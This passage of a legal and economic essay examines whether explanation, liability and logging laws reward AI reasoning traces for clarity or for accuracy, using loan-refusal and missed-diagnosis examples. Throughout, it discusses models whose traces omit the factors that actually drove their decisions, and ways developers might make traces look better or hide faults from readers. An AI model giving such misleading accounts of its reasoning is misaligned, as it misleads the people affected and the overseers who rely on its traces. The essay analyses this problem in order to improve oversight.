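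Pasting the loan trace into a notice would therefore breach the standard if the postcode was a principal reason, even though the notice would be specific and easy to understand. If both factors mattered in a borderline case, the lender would have to name both. Arunkumar V studied housing refusals in which explanations gave one true bar to admission and left out another, which shows how easily a model can produce a similarly incomplete notice.

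Regulation B does not require a creditor to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the creditor can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness as both naming the important factors and describing how they relate. The American rule covers the first requirement but mostly leaves out the second.

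The commentary does suggest ways to select the reasons when a lender uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. One is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose she earned 10 points for her debt ratio, against an average of 25 for those who barely passed, and 12 points for her years in work, against an average of 15. Her shortfalls are 15 and 3 points, so the debt ratio comes first on the notice. Another method compares her with the average of all applicants, and lenders may use any method that produces substantially similar results.

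This works because a scorecard's points determine the decision. The reasons for a refusal come from the same points, so an examiner can check them by repeating the subtraction. A language model that reads an application and writes "refuse" doesn't assign points to each factor. Its trace may describe the ratio as the deciding concern, but that description is more text from the model, and an examiner can't check it by repeating a calculation.

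It isn't even certain which part of the commentary would apply. Regulation B treats every system as "judgmental" unless it is a statistically sound scoring system derived from data on past applicants. A general-purpose language model that hasn't been validated this way would probably count as judgmental. For judgmental systems, the commentary ties the reasons to the factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed, but a fully automated refusal involves no such person. A lender might argue that its model reviewed everything mentioned in the trace, so the ratio counts as a factor the model considered even though it made no difference to the result. The best answer is that the lender must give the principal reasons for the refusal, and a factor with no effect on the result cannot have been one of them.

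The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, it said that a creditor cannot use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also cautioned that creditors who use post-hoc explanation methods, which approximate a model's behaviour, must be able to validate those approximations. In the second, from 2023, it warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if that item did not reflect the real reason. The circulars are guidance that new leadership can withdraw without changing the accuracy standard, which comes from Regulation B and its commentary.

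Loring (2025), a lawyer who advises companies on AI, doubts that these laws work in practice. *The Explainability Illusion* argues that lenders can satisfy regulators with explanations based on conventional factors while missing what the model relied on. One example is a refusal that attributes 40% of the decision to a credit score and 30% to an income ratio. The article mentions recent enforcement actions but names none, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is. Such a notice would not satisfy Regulation B if it left out a principal reason, but it would appear to comply, and the violation would go undetected as long as nobody tested the explanation.

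### Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came close to requiring a faithful explanation. As passed, it required a deployer that used a high-risk system in an adverse decision about a loan, a job or similar matters to disclose the principal reasons for the decision and how, and to what degree, the system had contributed. A trace that discussed only the ratio would not have met the first requirement if the postcode was a principal reason, nor would it have shown how much the bank relied on the model. The state's attorney general was to enforce the act. However, the legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 amid calls to rewrite it, so the 2024 wording is better read as an example of drafting than as a guide to what Colorado now requires.

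California's privacy regulator took a different approach in rules it completed in 2025. Businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. On request, they will have to explain the technology's logic in enough detail for a consumer to understand how it processed her information to produce its output. Because this wording refers to how her own data was processed, it implies that the explanation must be accurate, although it doesn't say so explicitly. A trace that hid the role of her postcode should therefore fail, but a business might defend it as a fair description of the logic.

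The California rules may not help the loan applicant, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, which includes much of what lenders collect. The rules are more likely to matter for someone seeking a job or a flat. Violations can lead to civil penalties or administrative fines.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, treats loan screening as "high-impact" AI. Companies that offer such systems must plan how to explain the final result and the main criteria behind it, as far as technically possible. The act also states a general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, subject to a similar limit. The ministry in charge can order a violator to comply, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government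 has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

The phrase about technical possibility could excuse a lot, since a lender might argue that the trace is the best explanation available. That defence would be weak in the loan example, because running the application again with a different postcode is technically possible and easy, and it would reveal a main criterion that the trace left out.

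### What someone can check from the letter

Officials can tell from a notice and its date whether it arrived on time, gives specific reasons and makes sense to an ordinary applicant. To find out whether the reasons are true, they need access to the model and the original application, and they must decide which details to change when they test the model. The European Union's 2026 amendments give the AI Office power to order access to systems it supervises, so it could run such a check. But neither these amendments nor the other laws require a lender to test a trace before sending it to an applicant.

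Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, offer one reason for this gap. They argue that the law developed its duties to give reasons with human decision-makers in mind. A person who has to justify a refusal may think harder about it, and may hesitate to sign a reason she knows to be false. A model is under no such social pressure, so the duty does less to improve the decision. In their view, the remaining effect of an explanation is that it can make people trust the system, whether or not the system deserves it.

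Their article is about software that explains other software's predictions, and it came out before reasoning models were common. A trace probably makes the problem worse, because it already reads like a careful loan officer's notes. But these duties bind the lender, not the model. A lender's managers do respond to pressure, and they could rerun a sample of refusals before relying on the traces. Whether they would do so depends on how likely they think it is that anyone will check.

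| Duty | Who owes it, and when | What they must provide | Sanction | Accurate, or only clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Controller, on request, after a solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in concise and intelligible form | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Both |
| AI Act, Article 86 (since August 2026, but of doubtful reach before December 2027) | Deployer, on request, after a decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | National penalties; AI Office fines for some companies | Clear; accuracy is at most implied |
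| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider, when it supplies a high-risk system | Instructions for the deployer | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Both, but about the system in general |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Creditor, generally within 30 days of a completed application | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | Damages and enforcement by regulators | Accurate about the factors; need not explain how they counted |
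| California privacy rules (compliance by January 2027) | Business, on request, after a significant decision with little human judgment | The logic applied to the person's data, and the outcome | Civil penalties or administrative fines | Clear; accuracy is implied |
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Deployer, after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, and how and how far the system contributed | Enforcement by the attorney general | Accuracy is implied |
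| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Company offering a high-impact system | The result and main criteria, as far as technically possible | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won | Clear, within technical limits |

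## Liability and disclosure rules that would pay for a trace

Article 86 of the AI Act and the American rules on credit notices govern what a company must explain to the person a decision affects. Liability law determines who pays when a decision causes harm. It could give credit for traces by lowering the damages a developer owes, by changing who has to prove what, or by letting a company use its traces as evidence that it acted properly. Most proposals for lower damages have not become law. The rules on proof and evidence already exist, and the European Union's newest ones apply from 9 December 2026.

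Much of this law concerns physical injury, so a medical example fits it better than the refused loan. Suppose a hospital uses diagnostic software built on a language model. The software reviews a patient's record and advises against a scan, and its trace cites her normal blood tests. But it would have advised the scan if another doctor had not written in the record that she exaggerates her symptoms. The trace doesn't mention that remark, and her tumour goes undetected for a year.

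### A discount for explainable systems

A 2025 proposal would reduce a developer's liability as the developer demonstrates more explainability. It was presented first as a poster at an AI safety conference in Tokyo, *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks*, and then as a talk at a public policy conference in Thailand, *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability*. It covers harms that developers cannot fully prevent, such as those from hallucinations (confident false statements) and specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its instructions but not their purpose. The proposal uses a game-theoretic model, which is a mathematical account of how people respond to one another's incentives. Courts would use industry-led benchmarks to judge whether a harm was unavoidable or came from poor design.

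The abstracts give no formula, but a simple one shows how the incentive could work. Suppose a court multiplies the damages D by (1 − ks), where s is the developer's benchmark score, from 0 to 1, and k is the largest possible discount. With damages of €1 million and k = 0.5, a developer that scores 0.4 owes €800,000 and one that scores 0.8 owes €600,000. A developer that expects ten such claims would save €2 million by raising its score from 0.4 to 0.8, so it has a financial reason to spend up to that amount on the improvement.

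The saving depends only on the score. A benchmark that measured whether people could follow the trace would reward clarity, and the models that Emmons and colleagues tested would already have done well on it. Checking whether traces disclosed planted hints would reward something closer to accuracy. The abstracts do not specify which kind of benchmark would be used, and the companies that stand to gain from the discount would strongly influence the choice.

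In 2018, the lawyer Yavar Bathaee proposed a sliding scale tied to transparency. Courts would keep the usual requirements of intent and causation for a transparent system under human supervision, and relax them for claimants as the system became more opaque and autonomous. Bathaee wrote before language models routinely produced reasoning traces, so a court that adopted the scale would have to decide whether a readable trace makes a model transparent. If the court decided that it does, the scale would create a legal incentive to make traces readable.

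*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) cites Bathaee's caution that stronger forms of liability suit areas where companies can predict the risks to some degree, for instance well enough for insurers to price them. It also cites his caution that liability can favour large firms by keeping new ones out of a market. An explainability discount might have the same effect if only large developers could afford to achieve a high score.

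Another way to reduce liability is a safe harbour, which protects a company that meets set conditions. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would give developers immunity from civil liability for some errors if they published certain documents. One is a model card, which the text on congress.wiki defines as a public description of a product's training data, evaluation, performance, limitations and safeguards. The description would have to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. The bill would therefore reward developers for publishing documents about the model, and if competitors wrote little about unfaithful traces, a developer might be able to write little too without losing immunity.

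### The case for rewarding explainability

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that documentation can both improve safety and lower a responsible developer's legal costs. They point to aircraft software, where strict standards require developers to document their work so that authorities can audit it, which they say has reduced uncertainty about liability without stifling innovation. They also cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get.

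Their model for a legal reward is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for nuclear accidents in the United States at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI companies to adopt rigorous documentation voluntarily, with a federal body certifying the companies. But they warn that before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, companies in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while ignoring uncomfortable facts. An AI developer could likewise keep excellent records of its traces without checking whether the traces are accurate.

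Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, make a more specific argument about medicine. They compare an "Oracle", which gives a diagnosis without reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains itself. Suppose that a doctor who rejects correct advice from the Oracle bears the full liability, L. If she follows wrong advice, she bears only a share of it, S, because the manufacturer may have to pay the rest. If the Oracle is right with probability p, her expected costs are:

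- following the advice = (1 − p) × S
- rejecting the advice = p × L

Following the advice is cheaper whenever p is greater than S/(S + L), which is one third if the doctor and the manufacturer would split the cost equally. A doctor who cared only about avoiding liability would then follow any Oracle that was right more than a third of the time, even when she thought it was wrong. Wei and colleagues argue that explanations would let her use her own expertise again, because she could see when the advice was poor.

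This is probably the strongest argument for trace credit, but it depends on accurate explanations. If an explanation helped the doctor catch a share q of the wrong advice and never led her to reject correct advice, her expected cost would fall to (1 − p)(1 − q) × S. In the scan example, many doctors would accept a trace that cites normal blood tests. Explanations like that would leave q close to zero and the patient no safer than with the Oracle.

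Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that a fair trial over harm from AI requires explainable AI, because without it the two sides cannot contest the evidence on equal terms. This is also a good reason to want explanations, but an unfaithful one could leave the patient worse off than none, because she might pay an expert to examine the blood tests and never learn about the remark.

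### Certificates and the burden of proof

A legislature can also help developers by changing what each side has to prove. The first version of California's SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Claimants usually have to prove carelessness anyway, but under this bill they would also have had to overcome the certificate.

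The organisation Fathom backed the bill. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to promote similar bills in other states, and that certification would be voluntary for companies. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom wants the certifying organisations to assess interpretability as well as matters such as child safety and privacy. The presumption would therefore reward accurate traces only if the certifiers tested them for accuracy.

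SB 813 became law in September 2026, but the digest of the final version no longer mentions a presumption. The law gives a state agency until 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating the certifying organisations. California is setting up a certification system without the reward, though a later law could add it.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new rules help claimants instead. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law, and not all are ready. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

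The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies that sell AI agents are liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The refused loan applicant therefore has no claim unless the refusal caused her a medically recognised injury. The patient may have one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but Wei and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could argue that software which misses a lesion is merely performing badly.

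The patient first has to give a court enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Article 9 then requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as necessary and proportionate. This would probably include the trace. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can order the defendant to present the evidence in an "easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate.

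If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The company may try to rebut that presumption. The patient still has to prove that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the court presumes causation if the defect is established and typically causes that kind of damage.

Articles 9 and 10 therefore reward a company for having a trace that a judge can understand. They do not directly reward accuracy, because a company that hands over a genuine but unfaithful trace has still disclosed it. According to the explanatory recitals to Directive 2024/2853, the evidence can include documents that the defendant creates by compiling or classifying what it already has. A readable summary of a long trace would be such a document. Because the defendant would write it, the patient should also ask for the raw trace.

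The recital's wording does not seem to cover new experiments. A court probably could not use Article 9 to make the company rerun the patient's record with the other doctor's remark removed, although it could order the company to disclose tests it had already run. National law may offer other ways to get such a test, for example through a court-appointed expert.

If the model's developer withholds the raw trace from the software company, the patient could also sue the developer, because the Directive covers manufacturers of defective components. She would have to argue that the model itself was defective.

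A clear trace might help the company avoid another of the Directive's presumptions. A claimant who faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, despite the disclosed evidence, only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The recitals give having to explain "the inner workings of an AI system" as an example of such difficulty. The company might reply that the patient faces no such difficulty because the trace already explains the decision, and that the trace shows a sound medical reason. A judge who accepted this would be rewarding the company for a plausible trace, whether or not it was faithful. The patient could answer that traces often omit what led to the answer, and the recitals say that she does not have to prove the difficulty.

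The Directive comes closer to rewarding accuracy where it refers to other safety laws. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Product Liability Reform* counts the AI Act among the sources of such requirements. Article 13 of that act will require correct instructions for high-risk systems. Once it applies, a provider that wrongly described its traces as complete might face the presumption, if the court accepts that Article 13 is a safety requirement of this kind.

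The Directive also prevents member states from applying a damages discount like the one proposed in 2025 to claims it covers. Article 15 bars them from limiting a company's liability to the injured person, and the text from the Council of the EU gives financial ceilings as an example of such a limit. Unless the EU amends the Directive, member states could offer a discount only for claims outside it.

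An earlier proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under some conditions, that a company's fault had caused the harm. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) advised companies using high-risk systems to limit this risk by avoiding black-box models and publishing adequate explanations of their systems' behaviour. The proposal's definition of the duty of care, which Kierans and colleagues quote, included the protection of fundamental rights, so the directive might have helped the loan applicant.

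The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the European lawmaker Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this had left. The same month, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the European Parliament was split over whether to bring such rules back.

### Logs as evidence

A trace can help a company in court even if no law gives credit for explanations. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. ComplexDiscovery describes recent orders that make people's prompts to AI systems subject to discovery, although one is on hold while a judge reviews it. A court that can order a party to hand over prompts could probably do the same for traces.

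One of the guide's exercises tests the claim that an AI agent's log is "the first draft of its operator's defense". An agent is a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might retrieve 400 passages, discard 380 and use several tools before it answers, but the log contains only what engineers chose to record. They also decide whether to keep records for 30 days or 400, and whether to log every request or one in 100. A log might show that a doctor approved the software's advice but not how long she spent on it.

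Engineers often make these choices to save money or to find faults, so the choices do not prove that the company was preparing a defence. But they determine which questions anyone can answer from the log, so opposing lawyers need to ask how the company designed it.

Companies also decide how long to keep traces. Until an American company should expect a lawsuit, it can usually delete its traces on a routine schedule, unless it has some other duty to keep them. After that, it must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant records. If it deletes electronic records to deprive the other side of them, the court may presume under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they were unfavourable. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to keep traces only once they should expect a lawsuit.

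Once its postponed high-risk rules apply, the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. These logs need not contain the full trace. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to bring a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible, and generally no more than ten years from when the product reached the market. The patient learns of her tumour after a year, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would have no logs left to disclose.

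Logging duties also affect the burden of proof. Under the Directive's recitals, courts should presume a defect if a product lacks the logging functions the law requires, so companies will have good reason to install them. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026. Such a standard could make logs more complete and easier to compare, but it could not make a trace faithful, because a log can accurately record a misleading trace. Both the logging duties and such a standard reward companies for keeping records, whether or not the recorded traces are faithful.

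The content of those records matters during the lawsuit. A trace in which the AI calmly weighs the blood tests helps the software company more than a faithful one in which it repeats the other doctor's remark. Courts will also have to decide whether a trace can prove what an AI agent intended, but a company's lawyers will prefer the calmer trace whatever the courts decide.

### Whether developers would want to know

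Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out whether its traces are accurate. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence, the law of harm through carelessness, as the best basis for lawsuits over general-purpose AI models. But the article argues that the threat of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society relies heavily on these developers to discover the risks.

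Suppose the software company reran 1,000 patient records without remarks like the other doctor's, and found that its traces usually left out the influence of those remarks. Later claimants could demand that result. The company would have nothing to hand over if it never ran the test, which gives it an incentive not to. Article 9 of the Directive creates the same incentive, since it covers only evidence the defendant already has.

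This seems to contradict Kierans and colleagues, who expect documentation to reduce a company's liability, but both arguments may be right about different documents. Records of careful procedures help a defendant, while a report of a known, unsolved problem helps the claimant. A company that listened only to its lawyers would probably write many records of its procedures and few reports of unsolved problems.

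Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits are not enough, and that government institutions or neutral experts should check whether developers are properly investigating risks. Ramakrishnan also proposes letting some claimants reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness, for example when a model clearly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. In such cases, traces would be less valuable as a defence because the claim would depend on what the model did.

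Avoiding tests may not protect a developer for long, because independent researchers run them too. Barez and colleagues argue that once unfaithful traces are public knowledge, they become a foreseeable risk that developers must address. A developer cannot fully excuse itself by pointing out that competitors ignore the risk. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A claimant could make the same argument about rerunning a few hundred patient records.

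Published research could also weaken a defence under the Directive. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Under the recitals, this depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the company knew. After several years of published hint tests, a developer could hardly argue that nobody could have discovered that traces leave things out. The patient would still have to connect the omission to her injury, perhaps by showing that her doctor read the trace, believed it and cancelled the scan.

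Foreseeability gives developers a reason to make traces more accurate, since a company that had measured and reduced the omissions could defend itself well. A cheaper response would be to warn that traces may not show what drove the advice. Under the Directive, courts must consider a product's presentation and instructions when they decide what safety people are entitled to expect, so a prominent warning might help. It would probably help less if the company had advertised the traces as a reason for doctors to trust the software.

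## Why a developer might improve the look of a trace rather than its accuracy

A judge or certifier can tell whether a trace is clear by reading it, but checking whether it is accurate takes tests that few laws require. A developer that earns trace credit for clarity therefore has little financial reason to pay for accuracy as well. Economists have studied such uneven rewards for decades, and their work helps show when a developer would improve clarity rather than accuracy, and how much testing would change that choice.

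### Paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their opening example is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics replied that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

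The same reasoning applies to a developer that divides its effort between the clarity of its traces (t₁) and their accuracy (t₂). Suppose that its costs depend only on the total effort, and that the law pays a₁ for each unit of measured clarity and a₂ for each unit of measured accuracy. The developer will work on both only if one more unit of either pays the same amount, and that amount covers the cost of the extra effort, C′:

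- a₁ = a₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

If nobody can measure accuracy, a₂ is zero, and any payment for clarity draws all the effort there.

Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that it can be better to offer no bonus. They prove this for a building contractor whose customer can measure punctuality but not care, and whose work is worthless if done without care. The customer does best to pay a fixed price, because a bonus for finishing on time would make the contractor neglect everything else. The proof assumes that the contractor willingly does some careful work without a bonus. Developers also have their own reasons to want accurate traces, so a reward for clarity could draw them away from work on accuracy that they would have done anyway.

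The result changes if working on one task makes the other cheaper. A developer that builds a system to store and search its traces, so that courts can read them, might find it cheaper to test them too. A reward for readable records would then also encourage accuracy. Training a model to write in a calm, professional tone is less likely to make testing cheaper.

Besides shifting effort in the way Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, rewarding a measure makes it less informative, because people then have a reason to push it up. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose careful models currently tend to write orderly traces, so an orderly trace is weak evidence of a careful decision. If developers start to earn money for orderly traces, careless models will write them too, and a judge will learn less from reading one.

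How much damage this does depends on what the law rewards. A rule that required only readable text would change little, because the models that Emmons and colleagues tested already wrote readable traces. A vaguer standard, such as a "clear and reasonable" explanation, would give developers more room to improve the look of a trace, because they can always make a readable trace more persuasive.

### An illustrative calculation

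Suppose, using invented figures, that legal credit for its reasoning traces is worth €3 million to a developer over a year's cases. Improving how the traces look costs €0.5 million, and making them faithful costs €2 million. If nobody tests the traces, either kind earns the credit. The developer would therefore improve their look, for a net gain of €2.5 million, rather than their accuracy, for a net gain of €1 million.

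Now suppose that a regulator tests a randomly chosen share of the cases, q. The test catches 70% of unfaithful traces but also wrongly fails 10% of faithful ones. Each failure costs the developer the credit for that case and brings a penalty. A developer that failed in every case would lose the whole €3 million and pay another €4 million. Its expected gains, in millions of euros, are:

- polished but unfaithful traces = 3 − 0.5 − 0.7q × (3 + 4) = 2.5 − 4.9q
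- faithful traces = 3 − 2 − 0.1q × (3 + 4) = 1 − 0.7q

Improving a trace's accuracy benefits the developer more than improving its look once q exceeds (2 − 0.5) / ((0.7 − 0.1) × (3 + 4)), or about 36%. None of the explanation duties described earlier requires anyone to test traces routinely, so the share actually tested is probably close to zero.

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

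| Change to the example | Share of cases to test before accuracy pays better |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Faithful traces cost €1 million, not €2 million | 12% |
| The credit is worth €6 million, not €3 million | 25% |
| The penalty is €12 million, not €4 million | 17% |
| There is no penalty beyond losing the credit | 83% |
| The test catches 40% of unfaithful traces, not 70% | 71% |
| The test catches 30% of unfaithful traces, not 70% | No share is enough |

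A larger credit lowers the threshold because the developer has more to lose by failing. Without testing, however, a larger credit does not improve accuracy, because polishing is still €1.5 million cheaper. The last two rows show how much depends on the quality of the test. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that AI rules that ignore what is technically feasible may amount to "window dressing" or backfire. A law that required faithful traces but relied on a test that caught only 30% of unfaithful ones would be an example.

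The calculation treats the test as fixed, but a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass, which would lower the 70% over time. It also charges the full cost of accuracy to a single year. If the work stayed useful for several years and earned the credit each year, accuracy would look much better.

The calculation also assumes that one company pays for the work and receives the credit. In the loan example, the bank would receive the credit, but the developer of the underlying model would have to do most of the work on accuracy. The bank might be able to improve only the summary. The calculation also leaves out the option of removing the problem itself. If the bank deleted postcodes from applications before the model read them, the model could not use them directly, and the trace could not conceal that use.

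### From the incentive to the trace

A developer could act on this incentive in at least five ways. The most direct is to reward the text of the trace during training. A second model could score each trace for clarity and professional tone, and training would make high-scoring traces more common. A trace that explained the applicant's debts well could score highly while omitting that her postcode mattered, because the scoring model has no way to detect the omission. A team could set this up purely to help customers follow the reasoning.

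Even a developer that scores only final answers can affect a model's traces. As Korbak and colleagues explain, the same parts of a model may produce both the answer and the trace, so training the model to give answers that please people can also change how it writes traces. People who compare answers may also prefer the ones that come with agreeable traces. If the developer trains an automated scorer on those preferences, the scorer can pass them on to the model even if it scores only the answers.

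A developer could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. Staff might remove digressions and stray remarks about applicants' neighbourhoods from a few thousand traces, then train the model to imitate the edited versions. The model might learn to omit such remarks while still letting the neighbourhood influence its decisions. Staff who thought the remarks were irrelevant could cause this without intending to hide anything.

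Choosing between versions of a model can have the same effect without any training on traces. Suppose a developer has ten versions and its compliance staff choose the one whose traces mention postcodes least. That version may rely on postcodes less than the others, or it may only mention them less, and staff who read only the traces cannot tell which. Korbak and colleagues describe a related problem, in which repeatedly using traces to find and repair faults in training may favour models whose faults do not show in their traces.

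Rewriting the displayed summary is probably the easiest way to make a trace look better. The developer only has to tell the summarizing model to be brief, avoid speculation and focus on financial reasons. The raw trace stays the same, but a refused applicant may never see it. Each instruction has an innocent purpose, but together they could lead the model to omit the only sentence that mentioned her postcode.

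The fifth method is to delete records, which can also be innocent, since companies delete data to save money and protect privacy. A developer could use any of the five methods to deceive, but none requires that intent, so a law that punished only deliberate deception would miss much of the problem.

### Traces that can be used against their owner

An accurate trace can cost its owner money by revealing something a court would hold against the owner. *Your Agent Transcripts Are Discoverable, and Legal Never Signed Off*, a July 2026 post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, gives the example of an AI agent that handles refunds. The agent writes that a customer is probably trying to exploit the refund policy and considers denying the claim. It then decides that a denial might be unfair and passes the case to a person. An engineer would see a safeguard working, but a lawyer could read out only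 the first part and argue that the company's system set out to reject an honest customer.

The post recommends keeping records of an agent's actions for at least a year, but keeping its reasoning for as short a time as the company can manage, measured in weeks. It suggests longer periods for regulated work such as finance and healthcare. This is one engineer's advice and does not show what companies usually do. A company that followed it would keep good evidence of what its model did but soon lose the model's own account of why.

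Courts limit what a company can delete. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would normally have deleted after 30 days, according to Password Protected's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026). The New York Times and other news organisations have since asked a judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* says that courts apply the same preservation test to AI records as to other electronic records, and that short default retention periods can turn an honest oversight into a legal problem.

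Preservation rules protect only traces that exist. If a company is barred from deleting a damaging trace once it expects a lawsuit, it has more reason to train its model never to write one.

Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that faithful traces expose the developer to an extra €0.5 million in claims because some of them reveal that postcodes mattered. The regulator would then have to test 48% of cases, rather than 36%, to make accuracy more profitable than polishing. If the extra claims came to €1 million, no amount of testing would make accuracy the most profitable choice. If the regulator tested enough to make polishing unprofitable, the developer would earn most by giving up the credit.

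The developer might then stop producing readable traces. For easy decisions, it could have the model answer without writing out any reasoning first. For harder ones, it could use a design that carries out several steps of reasoning in numerical form inside the model. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words.

Ramakrishnan's concern that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for risks resembles an argument in research on corporate crime. Coffee (2022) summarises critics who argue that harsh penalties can lead companies to monitor themselves less, and Hamdani and Klement make a similar argument about professional firms. They were writing about criminal liability, which threatens a firm far more than most claims over a loan or a diagnosis. But a readable trace is also a form of self-monitoring, and a developer may decide it costs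 too much.

Harsh penalties can even drive away honest developers, because some faithful traces wrongly fail the tests. If the regulator in the original example tests half of all cases, a developer with faithful traces would do better to give up the credit once the penalty exceeds €17 million. Above that level, it would lose more from the 10% of its traces that wrongly fail than it gains from the scheme.

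### How companies responded to earlier rules

There appears to be no direct evidence that a legal reward has changed how any developer trains its models to produce traces. Most of the proposed rewards have not become law, the existing ones are recent, and developers publish little about their training. Korbak and colleagues' warning about legal pressure is a prediction. The closest evidence is from older rules that gave companies credit for visible signs of good conduct, and from research on explanations of simpler models.

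The longest record comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in general terms, and employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations. Many of these did little to reduce discrimination. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that judges still came to treat the mere existence of such procedures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to do this when ruling on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent, and a model's reasons for a decision are also hard to observe.

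Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how judges' reliance on employers' procedures related to results in 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Each procedure that a judge relied on without examining it was associated with a fall of about two thirds in the odds that the employee won anything. The fall was only slightly larger, about 70%, for each procedure that the judge had examined and found adequate.

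In one case, an employer's harassment policy told employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, who was the man the employee was accusing. The court acknowledged this flaw but still relied on the policy in ruling for the employer. By the end of the century, judges were accepting at least one procedure without proper scrutiny in about a third of opinions.

Krieger and colleagues cannot tell whether the procedures changed judges' minds or gave them a convenient reason for decisions they had already made. This may not matter much to a company deciding what to spend money on, since employers with such procedures tended to win either way. In *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, a review of Edelman's book on the subject, Dobbin writes that what sustains these measures is "not evidence that they work, but evidence that they work in court".

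Dobbin also describes how personnel managers and diversity experts exaggerated legal risks to sell employers more compliance measures. Consultants could sell "court-ready" traces in the same way, and developers might buy them without knowing whether they were accurate.

The comparison is limited because an anti-discrimination policy does not explain a decision, and the statutes did not require employers to have such a policy. Some measures also worked. Krieger and colleagues cite research in which employers appointed more women and members of minorities as managers when they had to meet specific targets and answer for the results. This fits the calculation above, in which checking results can make real improvement the better investment.

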